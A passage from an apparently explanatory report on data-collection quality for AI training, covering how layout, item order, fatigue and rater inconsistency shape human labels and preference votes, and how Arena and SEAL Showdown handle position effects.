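Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with a label and on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels scored lowest, at 77.2%, when tested on labels from all five versions combined. The others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the classifier trained on version C labels scored lowest, at 68.1%, and the one trained on version B labels scored highest, at 70.4%. The single-screen classifier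 scored 69.0%.

Another measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random tweet with the label than to a random one without it. The single-screen classifier again did worst for offensive language (0.846, compared with 0.857 to 0.866 for the others). But it did best for hate speech (0.806, compared with 0.794 to 0.803), so no version was the worst source of training data overall.

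Kern and colleagues also tested every classifier on each version's labels separately. For offensive language, training on version A, the single-screen layout, gave the lowest performance across all the test sets. Classifiers also did not generally do better on labels from the layout they were trained on. So although four fifths of the labels in the combined test came from other layouts, that is probably not the main reason the single-screen classifier did poorly on it.

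The choice of test labels also affected the scores. When Kern and colleagues tested classifiers against single-screen labels, the classifiers scored worse at detecting offensive language and better at detecting hate speech. A developer who collects all test labels with one layout can't see this effect, because the same layout influences every label used for scoring.

The clearest evidence that layout can have a lasting effect is the agreement between versions, which Kern and colleagues measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance). For offensive language, the majority labels in versions B to E agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.74, and the classifiers trained on them agreed at 0.86 to 0.90, apparently because training averaged out much of the random disagreement between labelers. But labels from version A, the single-screen version, agreed with the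 others at 0.63 to 0.66, and its classifier at only 0.68 to 0.75. This pattern would be expected if the single screen had introduced bias as well as noise. For hate speech, the single-screen classifier agreed with the others about as well as they agreed among themselves.

Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts when collecting both training and test labels, so that no single layout determines what the classifier learns or how well it appears to perform.

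### Tweets that come later

The layout is fixed for each labeler, but fatigue, practice or the preceding tweets may change the labeler's judgment during a session. A hateful tweet may make the next one seem milder (a contrast effect) or more hateful (an assimilation effect).

The 2022 experiment provided preliminary evidence of contrast. People labeled a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when less hateful tweets came first, and 33% of the time when more hateful tweets came first. This 18-point difference is larger than any effect of layout in the second experiment, but the order was deliberately extreme, and a random order would rarely produce such a strong contrast.

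Beck, Eckman and others followed this up in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), which found that people became less likely to label a tweet as hateful or offensive the more tweets they had already labeled. In his dissertation, Beck describes the decline as statistically significant but small.

The decline could have several causes. Tired labelers may answer "no" by default, practiced labelers may apply the definitions more strictly, and labelers who have already seen many hateful tweets may find the next one mild by comparison. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not distinguish between such mechanisms. The decline is evidence against the possibility that people increasingly said "yes" to everything as they tired.

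A better test would place tweets with well-established labels at different points in the session. Fatigue should then produce more errors of both kinds later in the session, and learning should produce fewer. A contrast effect should depend on which tweets came just before.

The versions with two separate rounds provide some indirect evidence of fatigue. Classifiers scored worse against offensive language labels from the second round (version D) than against those from the first (version E). But hate speech labels did not show this pattern, and people in the second round had already seen every tweet. Eckman, Kern and colleagues mention motivated misreporting as another possibility in *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*. That seems less likely here than in the first experiment, since no answer shortened the task.

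*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for a different sign of fatigue, longer runs of identical labels, in three people who labeled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three labelers showed a consistent increase, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became more common. The labelers may have been choosing labels with less thought, but a change in the tweets could also lengthen the runs. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5. If one label makes up 60% and the others 20% each, the average is about 1.8, even if the labelers choose every label carefully.

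Earlier items do not always affect later ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggested labels for tables of companies' emissions, and the researchers varied how accurate the suggestions were on the first three screens. This did not change how people handled the next seven. The task had right answers, so people's standards may have had less room to shift than they do when judging hatefulness.

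Beck recommends showing items in random order. Each tweet is then equally likely to appear early or late, so the decline does not systematically affect some tweets more than others. But randomization does not remove the decline. If the chance that a labeler applies a label falls during a session, assigning 100 tweets per person would give a lower overall rate of labels than assigning 20. Random order also conflicts with active learning, a method in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses the items whose labels would help the model most. If the algorithm leaves the hardest items until last, an analyst can't tell whether the labels changed because of the items or because of the labelers.

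### The same tweets with language models

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They ran 12 versions of the task three times each. The versions differed in whether they asked for the two labels together or separately, showed one tweet or six at a time, and asked for a confidence score.

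Putting both labels on one screen lowered the human rate of offensive language labels by 6.0 points, but asking the models for both labels together, with offensive language first, raised their rate by an average of 2.7 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that experiments with people can't predict how a particular model will respond. The comparison is not exact, though, because the models had to answer for each label, while people could tick one box and move on, which may explain why the human rate fell.

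Showing six tweets at once lowered the rate at which models labeled tweets as offensive language by an average of 5.9 points. It raised the hate speech rate in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Across the versions without confidence scores, the standard deviation of the models' label rate was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people across their five versions.

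Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed how heavily a model's labels can depend on the layout. Median agreement between repeated runs was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it fell to 0.76 when Reiter and colleagues changed the version of the task.

### From tweets to AI answers

In all of these experiments, raters labeled individual tweets written by people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated them with AI outputs, randomly varying the layout and then training models on the resulting labels.

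Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) ran the closest test of item order in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They asked 94 people to rate pairs of AI answers to 100 prompts. Each person judged 20 pairs, reading or hearing the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer from 1 to 100, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

People worked faster as the session went on, but their average ratings did not drift. Broukhim and colleagues attribute the speedup to greater efficiency rather than declining effort, and suggest that sessions of up to an hour are viable. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since at the average time per pair, 20 pairs took about 26 minutes for text and 45 minutes for speech. A stable average also does not show that people were still careful, because a tired rater could give the same average score while becoming worse at telling good answers from bad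 ones. With 94 raters, the study could easily have missed a decline as small as the one in the tweet experiment.

The study did find a position effect, with people rating the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. The effect did not differ significantly between text and speech. Satisficing theory predicts primacy for written options, but these readers could not see both answers at once, so their task was more like listening to an interviewer.

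The findings on layout are most relevant when raters answer several questions about one AI response, such as whether it is harmful, makes false claims or ignores the instructions. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters several questions of this kind on one screen. The tweet experiments suggest that raters could report fewer problems when they tick boxes in a list than when they answer separate questions. The effect could be larger for AI responses, since long responses take more effort to judge than tweets, but nobody seems to have measured it.

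The gradual decline in labels should matter less when raters compare two answers. If a rater becomes five points more lenient by the end of a session, a single score rises by five points, but in a comparison both answers gain equally and the verdict stays the same. This holds only if the change affects both answers equally. A tired rater who starts choosing at random, or who reads only the first answer closely, would still distort the preference dataset.

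## People who rate the same AI answer differently

A developer who suspects that some raters choose at random can show them the same item twice and check whether their answers match. Preference datasets rarely include repeats, so in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. They argue that many ratings do not express a preference, and that developers should test for this before deciding how to combine different people's ratings.

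### The search for repeated items

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked with language models about topics of their choice. Each person typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the person could not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each new message.

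In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful AI answer would be. Each person rated all the prompts in a different random order.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They kept pairs of texts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

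Both rates include differences that a careful rater could defend. The two AI answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while the other asked what personal details the school keeps about 13- and 14-year-olds. People rated the second prompt 22.7 points higher on average, and anyone whose two ratings differed by that much counted as inconsistent.

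A stricter count in the same paper avoids this problem. For the three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. For the other four pairs of prompts, the milder prompt scored more than 15 points above the worse one in 31 of 392 pairs of ratings (7.9%). Together these make up 11.6% of the 673 pairs of ratings, about a third of the original rate.

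Even this count depends on one researcher's view of which prompts mean the same thing. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The whole group rated the first request 15 points higher on average, so its wording may have suggested a clearer intent to cause an accident, though a gap of 100 points is still hard to justify.

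Ghafouri and colleagues also report two very different PRISM results at the same similarity cutoff of 0.9. One covers 683 pairs, of which 19.9% were inconsistent. The other, from their test of whether the cutoff mattered, covers 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. They do not explain the difference. The larger number is close to the 42,306 pairs of competing answers that Kirk and colleagues count in PRISM, so it may consist mostly of different models' answers to the same message. In that case, many of the apparent inconsistencies could be ordinary preferences, as when a person gives a good answer 80 and a poor one 40. The claim that a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs appears to come from this larger pool, and it deserves little weight until someone explains the difference.

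### Forty-four identical answers

The best evidence in PRISM is 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
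| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the answer or the task | 4 | The model repeated the user's message back | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agreed with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

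The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people often gave unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Work on constructed preferences comes from psychology, where one classic finding is that people may choose A over B but rate B higher when they score the two separately.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge the same AI answers by scoring each from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two. A student's scores and choices gave the same result (first answer, second answer or no preference) 60% of the time. Two students choosing between the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Most of the mismatches within a student involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the student favored opposite answers.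 The students used the two formats at different times, so some of these mismatches could be ordinary noise instead of an effect of the format.

The classification of the 44 cases is less certain than the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but they had already used the type of content to classify the cases. People can also have views about greetings, since a friendly "Hi there!" may be fine the first time and irritating the third.

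They also describe the scores as coming from separate occasions, which seems doubtful in many cases. PRISM showed two replies from the same model after each message after the first, and Kirk and colleagues note that duplicates usually arose when one message drew identical replies. The person would then have seen both copies at once, and might have marked one down for adding nothing. The "Hello" reply has three scores, so at least one must have come from another point in the conversations.

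Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from people who never moved it. Those scores would be missing answers rather than evidence of unstable preferences.

The researchers selected these 44 cases for their large gaps, so the cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves. Kirk and colleagues found that people's scores for duplicate answers were generally close. Based partly on these duplicates, they recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie.

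Another objection is that a reward model can already treat inconsistent ratings as noise. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that a non-attitude leaves no preference to estimate. The distinction is useful in principle, but a single score of 50 looks the same whether it comes from indifference, ambivalence or an untouched slider.

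Consistent ratings do not necessarily measure what the developer wants. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be consistent across repeated ratings while judging a different quality.

### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent people affect the overall verdict on what is harmful. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they measured inconsistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers calculated what they call the inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of the person's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied as much within the theme as they would across unrelated prompts.

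People with lower ratios gave higher average harm ratings (correlation −0.65), and the more consistent half of the group rated harm 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments.

The measure itself could produce much of this pattern. The prompts in a theme are different requests, which Li and colleagues deliberately varied from harmless to dangerous, so a person can rate them differently without being inconsistent. If someone considers nearly everything harmful, their ratings have less room to vary. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for people who use only a small part of the scale, but it does not fully solve the problem.

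Suppose a strict rater gives 10 to the mildest fifth of the 150 prompts and 90 to the rest, while a lenient rater gives 90 to the most dangerous fifth and 10 to the rest. Their ratings have the same overall variance. Now take a theme with five prompts, two from the most dangerous fifth and none from the mildest. The strict rater gives all five a 90, so the ratio of variance within the theme to overall variance is 0. The lenient rater gives two 90s and three 10s, for a ratio of about 1.9. The lenient rater looks worse than random despite never making a contradictory judgment.

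A theme made up mostly of mild prompts would have the opposite effect. But the themes probably lean toward harmful prompts, because a harmless prompt is more likely to fit no theme and so count only toward the person's usual variance.

Careless answers could also contribute. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50 and have a ratio near 1. If careful raters average more than 50, someone answering at random will look lenient without holding lenient views. Repeating identical prompts would help separate these explanations, since only a careless rater would contradict themselves.

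The best-known result of the analysis is that dropping inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix supports a figure of 11.3%. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, using 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Compared with draws from the whole group, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure looks like the sum of the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the first count describes dropping inconsistent raters.

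Dropping any half of the raters would flip some labels. Li and colleagues designed the dataset so that 64% of the prompts come from the three middle levels of harm, where a small change in the raters can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many labels flip when a random half is dropped, so it is unclear how many of the 17 are related to consistency. The two halves' average ratings differ by 13.2 points, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6.

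The analysis therefore shows a real association between the ratio and harm ratings, but not that unstable raters bias the labels. This matters for the paper's proposal to give inconsistent raters less weight when training a reward model. If the ratio partly measures leniency, this weighting would make the reward model stricter by discounting people with a different view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

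### Order and inattention

Neither analysis tests the effect of presentation order. Ghafouri and colleagues define a measure of order consistency, similar to a swap test, but do not calculate it for either dataset. Li and colleagues randomized the order, but this does not remove sequence effects from each person's ratings. If someone saw one reactor request after a harmless question and the other after something worse, contrast could explain part of the gap. In PRISM, a reply might also have looked better next to a poor one.

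Dsouza and Kovatchev checked for position effects by comparing how often students chose the first-listed and second-listed answers, which does not require showing any pair twice. The students chose the first in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. The first-listed answers had received somewhat higher scores when the students judged answers one at a time, so the difference probably reflects quality more than position.

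Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items sensibly. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, which they would not expect if it came only from random error or disengagement.

The attention checks in the PluriHarms task are only weak evidence that a person read every prompt carefully. Li and colleagues included three, each telling people to give a rating within a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. This should remove almost everyone who never reads the prompts. But a person who skims one prompt in five at random still has at least a 51% chance of reading all three checks properly (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and skimming a single prompt is enough to produce a pair of ratings like 100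 and 0.

The clear-cut items have a similar limitation. Six prompts from other datasets had obvious answers, and the group rated the harmful ones 92 on average and the harmless ones 7. These ratings show that people understood the scale and usually applied it, but they are little evidence of how hard people worked on the borderline prompts that make up most of the dataset.

Low effort could still explain differences in ratings even when those differences are linked to content. Satisficing theory predicts less careful answers when a question is difficult or seems pointless, and rating a reply to "Hello" is especially likely to seem pointless. Inattention and non-attitudes may often occur together, because people have little reason to concentrate on something they have no view about.

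### Shortcuts that leave traces

Writing tasks leave more evidence of how a person worked than a rater's verdict does. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. The researchers asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer without the passage. They collected 1,225 questions and recorded how long people worked and what they typed.

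The researchers looked for six signs that question writers took shortcuts: spending little time, writing little, listing the correct answer first, taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, reusing wording across questions, and copying from the passage. Writers who list the correct answer first put an order effect into the data. If the correct answer usually comes first, a model can learn to prefer the first option, unless someone shuffles the options before training.

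To check that these signs reflected a tendency to take shortcuts, the researchers gave 49 of the writers cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People who showed more of the signs tended to do worse, with medium-strength correlations. The signs also clustered in the same people. 14% of writers were in the top quarter on at least four of the six signs, compared with about 4% if the signs were unrelated. However, some of the signs naturally go together, such as working quickly and writing little.

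The shortcuts made questions easier to answer without all the material. Models that saw only part of it, such as the passage and options without the question, did better on questions from people who took more shortcuts. The link was weak for time and amount of writing, the two signs closest to satisficing, and stronger for several other signs.

Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on questions from the third of writers who took the most shortcuts and tested them on everyone else's questions. When they ranked writers by a score that combined the signs of shortcut-taking, the model answered 83.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on a random group of writers. This fits the idea that models learn the writers' habits. But the models were tested on different questions, and putting the shortcut-takers' easier questions in the training set leaves harder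 ones for the test. That could lower the score even if the model had learned nothing harmful from the shortcut-takers.

Shortcuts were not noticeably more common with longer passages or later in a person's work. But nobody was supposed to write more than 32 questions, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue in longer jobs.

### The cost of checking raters

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of checks for new preference datasets.

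| Level | Extra cost | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 5–10% | Repeat 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between |
| Targeted | 15–25% | Add differently worded versions of 10–15% of the items |
| Research-grade | 50% or more | Collect 20–30% of the ratings again after one to two weeks, randomize the order of items, compare groups of raters and interview 10–20 of them |

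In the example of the lightweight level, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250. The targeted level can cost less than the table suggests if different people see the different wordings, because someone has to write the alternatives but no extra ratings are needed.

The lightweight level works only for people who do a lot of rating. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which requires roughly 190 to 400 items at a repeat rate of 5–8%. The average participant in PRISM rated about 49 answers, and even the 150 prompts in PluriHarms would be too few. Twenty repeats also give only a rough estimate of consistency. A person who is consistent 80% of the time would usually score between 60% and 95%. This is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary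 raters by reliability.

Oddly, order randomization appears only at the most expensive level, even though software can do it at almost no cost. Measuring how much order affects each person costs more because it requires repeated ratings.

### Tools against low effort

Attention checks catch bots and people who are not reading, but they miss occasional lapses and people who read every word without thinking about the choice. They can also exclude careful people who slip once. Someone who misreads 2% of items has about a 6% chance of failing at least one of three checks, close to the 7% of people Li and colleagues removed. Excluding people only after two failures would keep many of these careful raters, but also more careless ones.

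Items with known answers identify raters who have misunderstood the task or reversed the scale, but not those who do well on obvious cases and guess on hard ones. They work best on factual questions, such as whether an answer contains a calculation error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* explains that on questions of value, a designer's "correct" labels test whether raters agree with the designer. That is reasonable if the raters' job is to apply a company's policy, but if they are supposed to represent the public, the test removes people for holding minority views.

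Repeated items catch random answering without requiring anyone to decide which answer is right. However, a rater who gives every answer a 50 will pass. So will one who always picks the answer on the left, if the repeated pair appears in the same order. Swapping the two answers in some of the repeats would expose this habit. Excluding raters who contradict themselves can also remove people who are torn between two answers or who changed their minds after seeing more examples. It is fairer to judge raters on repeated pairs that differ clearly in quality, and to treat contradictions on close pairs as information about the pair.

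Setting a minimum time, or flagging very fast work, catches people who could not have read the answers. But it misses anyone who leaves the page open while doing something else, and it can exclude fast readers and experts. Speed was also a weak sign of poor questions in the study by Malaviya and colleagues. Setting a maximum time may cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because time pressure encourages shortcuts. It also excludes slow readers and people working in a second language. Flagging unusually fast work for someone to review, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, is safer than rejecting it automatically.

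Shorter sessions should reduce fatigue, although the survey experiments on questionnaire length gave mixed results. Shorter sessions do not help with people who take shortcuts from the first item. They exclude nobody directly, but they leave fewer ratings per person, which makes it harder to tell a careless rater from one whose ratings look careless by chance. Splitting each person's work over several days avoids the loss of ratings if they come back.

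Better pay may encourage raters to take care, though it does not identify careless raters. PRISM paid £9 an hour and PluriHarms paid $15, but neither study compared pay rates, so they cannot show whether higher pay produces better ratings. How raters earn the money probably matters too. Payment per item rewards speed, and a bonus for agreeing with other raters rewards guessing the majority answer. Withholding pay after a failed check also punishes careful raters who are wrongly flagged.

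People who choose "no preference" may mean that the answers are equally good, that they can't tell, or that they don't care, so the choice alone doesn't show who is avoiding work. Separate buttons for a tie and for "unsure" would help. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose "no preference" in 20% of cases, roughly as often as their separate scores gave neither answer an advantage, which suggests that they weren't using it mainly to avoid work. If the developer discards every tie, the dataset loses the judgments of people who compared the answers carefully and found them equal, and a rater who always picks a side has more influence on the result.

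## Public voting on two answers side by side

On public voting sites, anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A developer who pays raters can repeat items, insert attention checks and exclude people who fail them. Public sites have much less control, and most people vote only a few times, so the sites depend on large numbers of votes, random assignment and statistical corrections. The best-known site is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began collecting votes in April 2023. The data company Scale AI launched a competitor, SEAL Showdown, in 2025.

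### What voters see

On the original site, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Visitors who can't decide may continue the conversation before voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. In a more recent set of votes reported in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner.

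Arena assigns the sides at random. FastChat, the site's open-source code from 2024, draws one model, then a second, and then a random number that decides which goes on the left. The code also updates the display less often for several Google models, whose text arrives in larger chunks and would otherwise appear too quickly.

Since May 2025, visitors have been able to ask a follow-up question after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context (LMArena, 2025). After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 70% of votes are the first in their session.

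Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a different setup. People chat with a model of their choice, and the Showdown app occasionally invites them to compare two answers. They can decline before seeing either one. One answer comes from the model they were already using (the in-flow model) and the other from another model. The app hides both models' names and offers four choices: left preferred, right preferred, both good and both bad. The conversation then continues from the winning answer, or from the in-flow model's answer after a tie. Scale AI does not explain how the app decides which answer goes on the left.

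Satisficing theory gives some reason to expect careful votes on these sites. People wrote the question themselves, so they probably care about the answer, and few of them vote long enough to get tired. About 60% of Showdown's participants took part in three comparisons or fewer. But a Showdown comparison interrupts someone who wanted to continue a conversation, and they can continue it by clicking any of the four buttons.

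### From votes to scores

Both platforms fit a Bradley-Terry model with one score per AI model. In Arena's version, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, each vote codes the left-hand model as +1, the right-hand model as −1 and all others as 0. The predicted log-odds of a win for the left-hand model (the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are its score minus the right-hand model's score. After Arena rescales the scores, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes if the two answers have the same style (*RSI Arena*, 2026).

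Arena's formula has no term for which side an answer appears on. This does little harm when sides are assigned at random, although a left-side advantage would still pull the scores together slightly. If the left answer won 55% of votes between equally good models, and the advantage in log-odds were the same for every pair, the score gaps between closely matched models would be about 1% too small.

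Careless voting could pull models' scores closer together, especially when two models are so similar that choosing takes effort. But in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores predicted. They suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. This is evidence that voters do not simply guess when models are similar, but it tells us little about how carefully they vote in general.

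### Showdown's intercept and in-flow indicator

Scale AI adds a fixed intercept and an indicator for the in-flow model, the one already in the conversation, to the Bradley-Terry formula. The intercept can absorb an average advantage for the left side, and the indicator can absorb an average advantage for the in-flow model. Scale AI does not publish either estimate.

The terms can separate the advantage of being on the left from the advantage of being in-flow. Suppose that, between equally strong models, the left answer wins 60% of the time when it comes from the in-flow model and 45% when it comes from the opponent. In log-odds, these are 0.41 and −0.20. If the indicator is +1 when the in-flow model is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, the intercept is 0.10 and the in-flow effect is 0.30. Being on the left would by itself raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.5%,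 and being in-flow would by itself raise it to about 57.5%.

This works only if the in-flow model appears on both sides. If it were always on the left, no analysis could separate the advantage of being in-flow from the advantage of being on the left. The correction for being in-flow matters because people use some models far more than others. GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model in Showdown's chat app, so it probably had the in-flow advantage unusually often.

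The in-flow indicator also combines several causes. People may be used to the model's style, or the opponent may do poorly at continuing a conversation that another model began. People may also have chosen the in-flow model because it suits them. That is a real preference, but the indicator removes its average effect along with the others.

Showdown's correction uses a single indicator, so it is accurate only if every model benefits equally from being in-flow. Arena's data give some reason to doubt that. LMArena found that all Gemini models did worse in follow-up votes than in first votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model. If models differ this much in how they handle another model's text, Showdown's correction will be too large for some and too small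 for others.

Nor can the intercept reveal careless voters whose opposite habits cancel, as they could in the telephone surveys.

### Measured position effects

The largest published position effect in human choices between AI outputs comes from programmers. For *Copilot Arena* (2025), Chi, Chen and colleagues built a code editor extension that shows two suggested completions, one above the other, in random order. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. In 11,604 votes from 1,642 people, they chose the top completion 86% of the time.

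The median time to choose was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude that people were not pressing Tab automatically, but six seconds may be long enough to read the top completion, find it acceptable and skip the other, which would be weak satisficing. When the two completions were similar, people took longer to choose the bottom one but not the top one, which also suggests that many who chose the top one did not compare them closely. In an earlier study of programmers, *Grounded Copilot* (2022), one participant inspected the first suggestion more deeply and then skimmed the rest.

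The keys are another possible cause, since Tab is easier to press than Shift+Tab and many programmers already use it to accept a suggestion. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to votes between two chat answers with equally convenient buttons. Reversing the keys would help separate the effect of habit from that of position.

Even with random order, the bias toward the top answer probably made the models look much more alike. Chi and colleagues' scores imply that the best model would beat the worst 55% of the time. If the top position gave the same log-odds advantage in every pair, that figure would be about 61% without the bias.

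Paid annotators comparing chat answers showed a much smaller difference, in the opposite direction. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair and combined their verdicts. Across about 9,100 pairs, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. The 5.1-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

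Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which could explain the difference without a position effect. The annotators also gave the second answer the higher helpfulness score more often than the first (39.3% against 33.9%), but they saw both answers when scoring, so position could have affected the scores too. A swap test on some of the pairs could have distinguished the two explanations.

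Results from other studies differ on the direction. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared answers from 12 models and found that crowd workers had a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers reversed. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average and didn't particularly favor either option. If 10% of the verdicts had changed and every change had favored the first option, its share would have risen only from 50% to 55%.

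These results do not show that people generally favor the first or the second AI answer. They come from different layouts and different kinds of raters, and only the completion study both randomized the order and reported how often people chose each position.

### How to measure a left-side advantage in Arena votes

Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of the position effect in Arena's or Showdown's votes. Researchers could estimate it for Arena from the public dataset arena-human-preference-140k. LMArena collected these votes between April and July 2025, and each record lists both models and gives the result as model A, model B, a tie or both bad. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* counts 128,287 votes on 53 models in the release.

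The simplest estimate is the left answer's share of votes that have a winner. If the left answer won L of n such votes, then

p = L / n

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Liu (2026) compared winners with losers in about 98,000 votes from this dataset. With that many votes, the standard error of the left answer's win rate would be about 0.16 percentage points. If the left answer won 50,000 of them, or 51.0%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50.7% to 51.3%, which excludes 50%. This advantage would equal about seven points on Arena's scale.

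An analyst should first confirm that "model A" still means the left-hand answer, as it did in the 2024 code, and that the site still assigns sides at random. Votes in the same session are not independent, and one session contained at least 118. Using only the first vote from each session would leave roughly 69,000 votes and raise the standard error to about 0.19 points. The analyst should report ties separately, because position may also lead people to choose a side when they would otherwise have declared a tie.

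Reprocessed versions of the data may be useless for studying order effects. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined an earlier set of Arena votes with other datasets and randomly relabeled the answers A and B. That was sensible for their study of what judges prefer, but it means the labels no longer match the answers' positions on the screen. An even split between A and B in such data is therefore not evidence of whether voters favored one side.

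### Length, formatting and loading time

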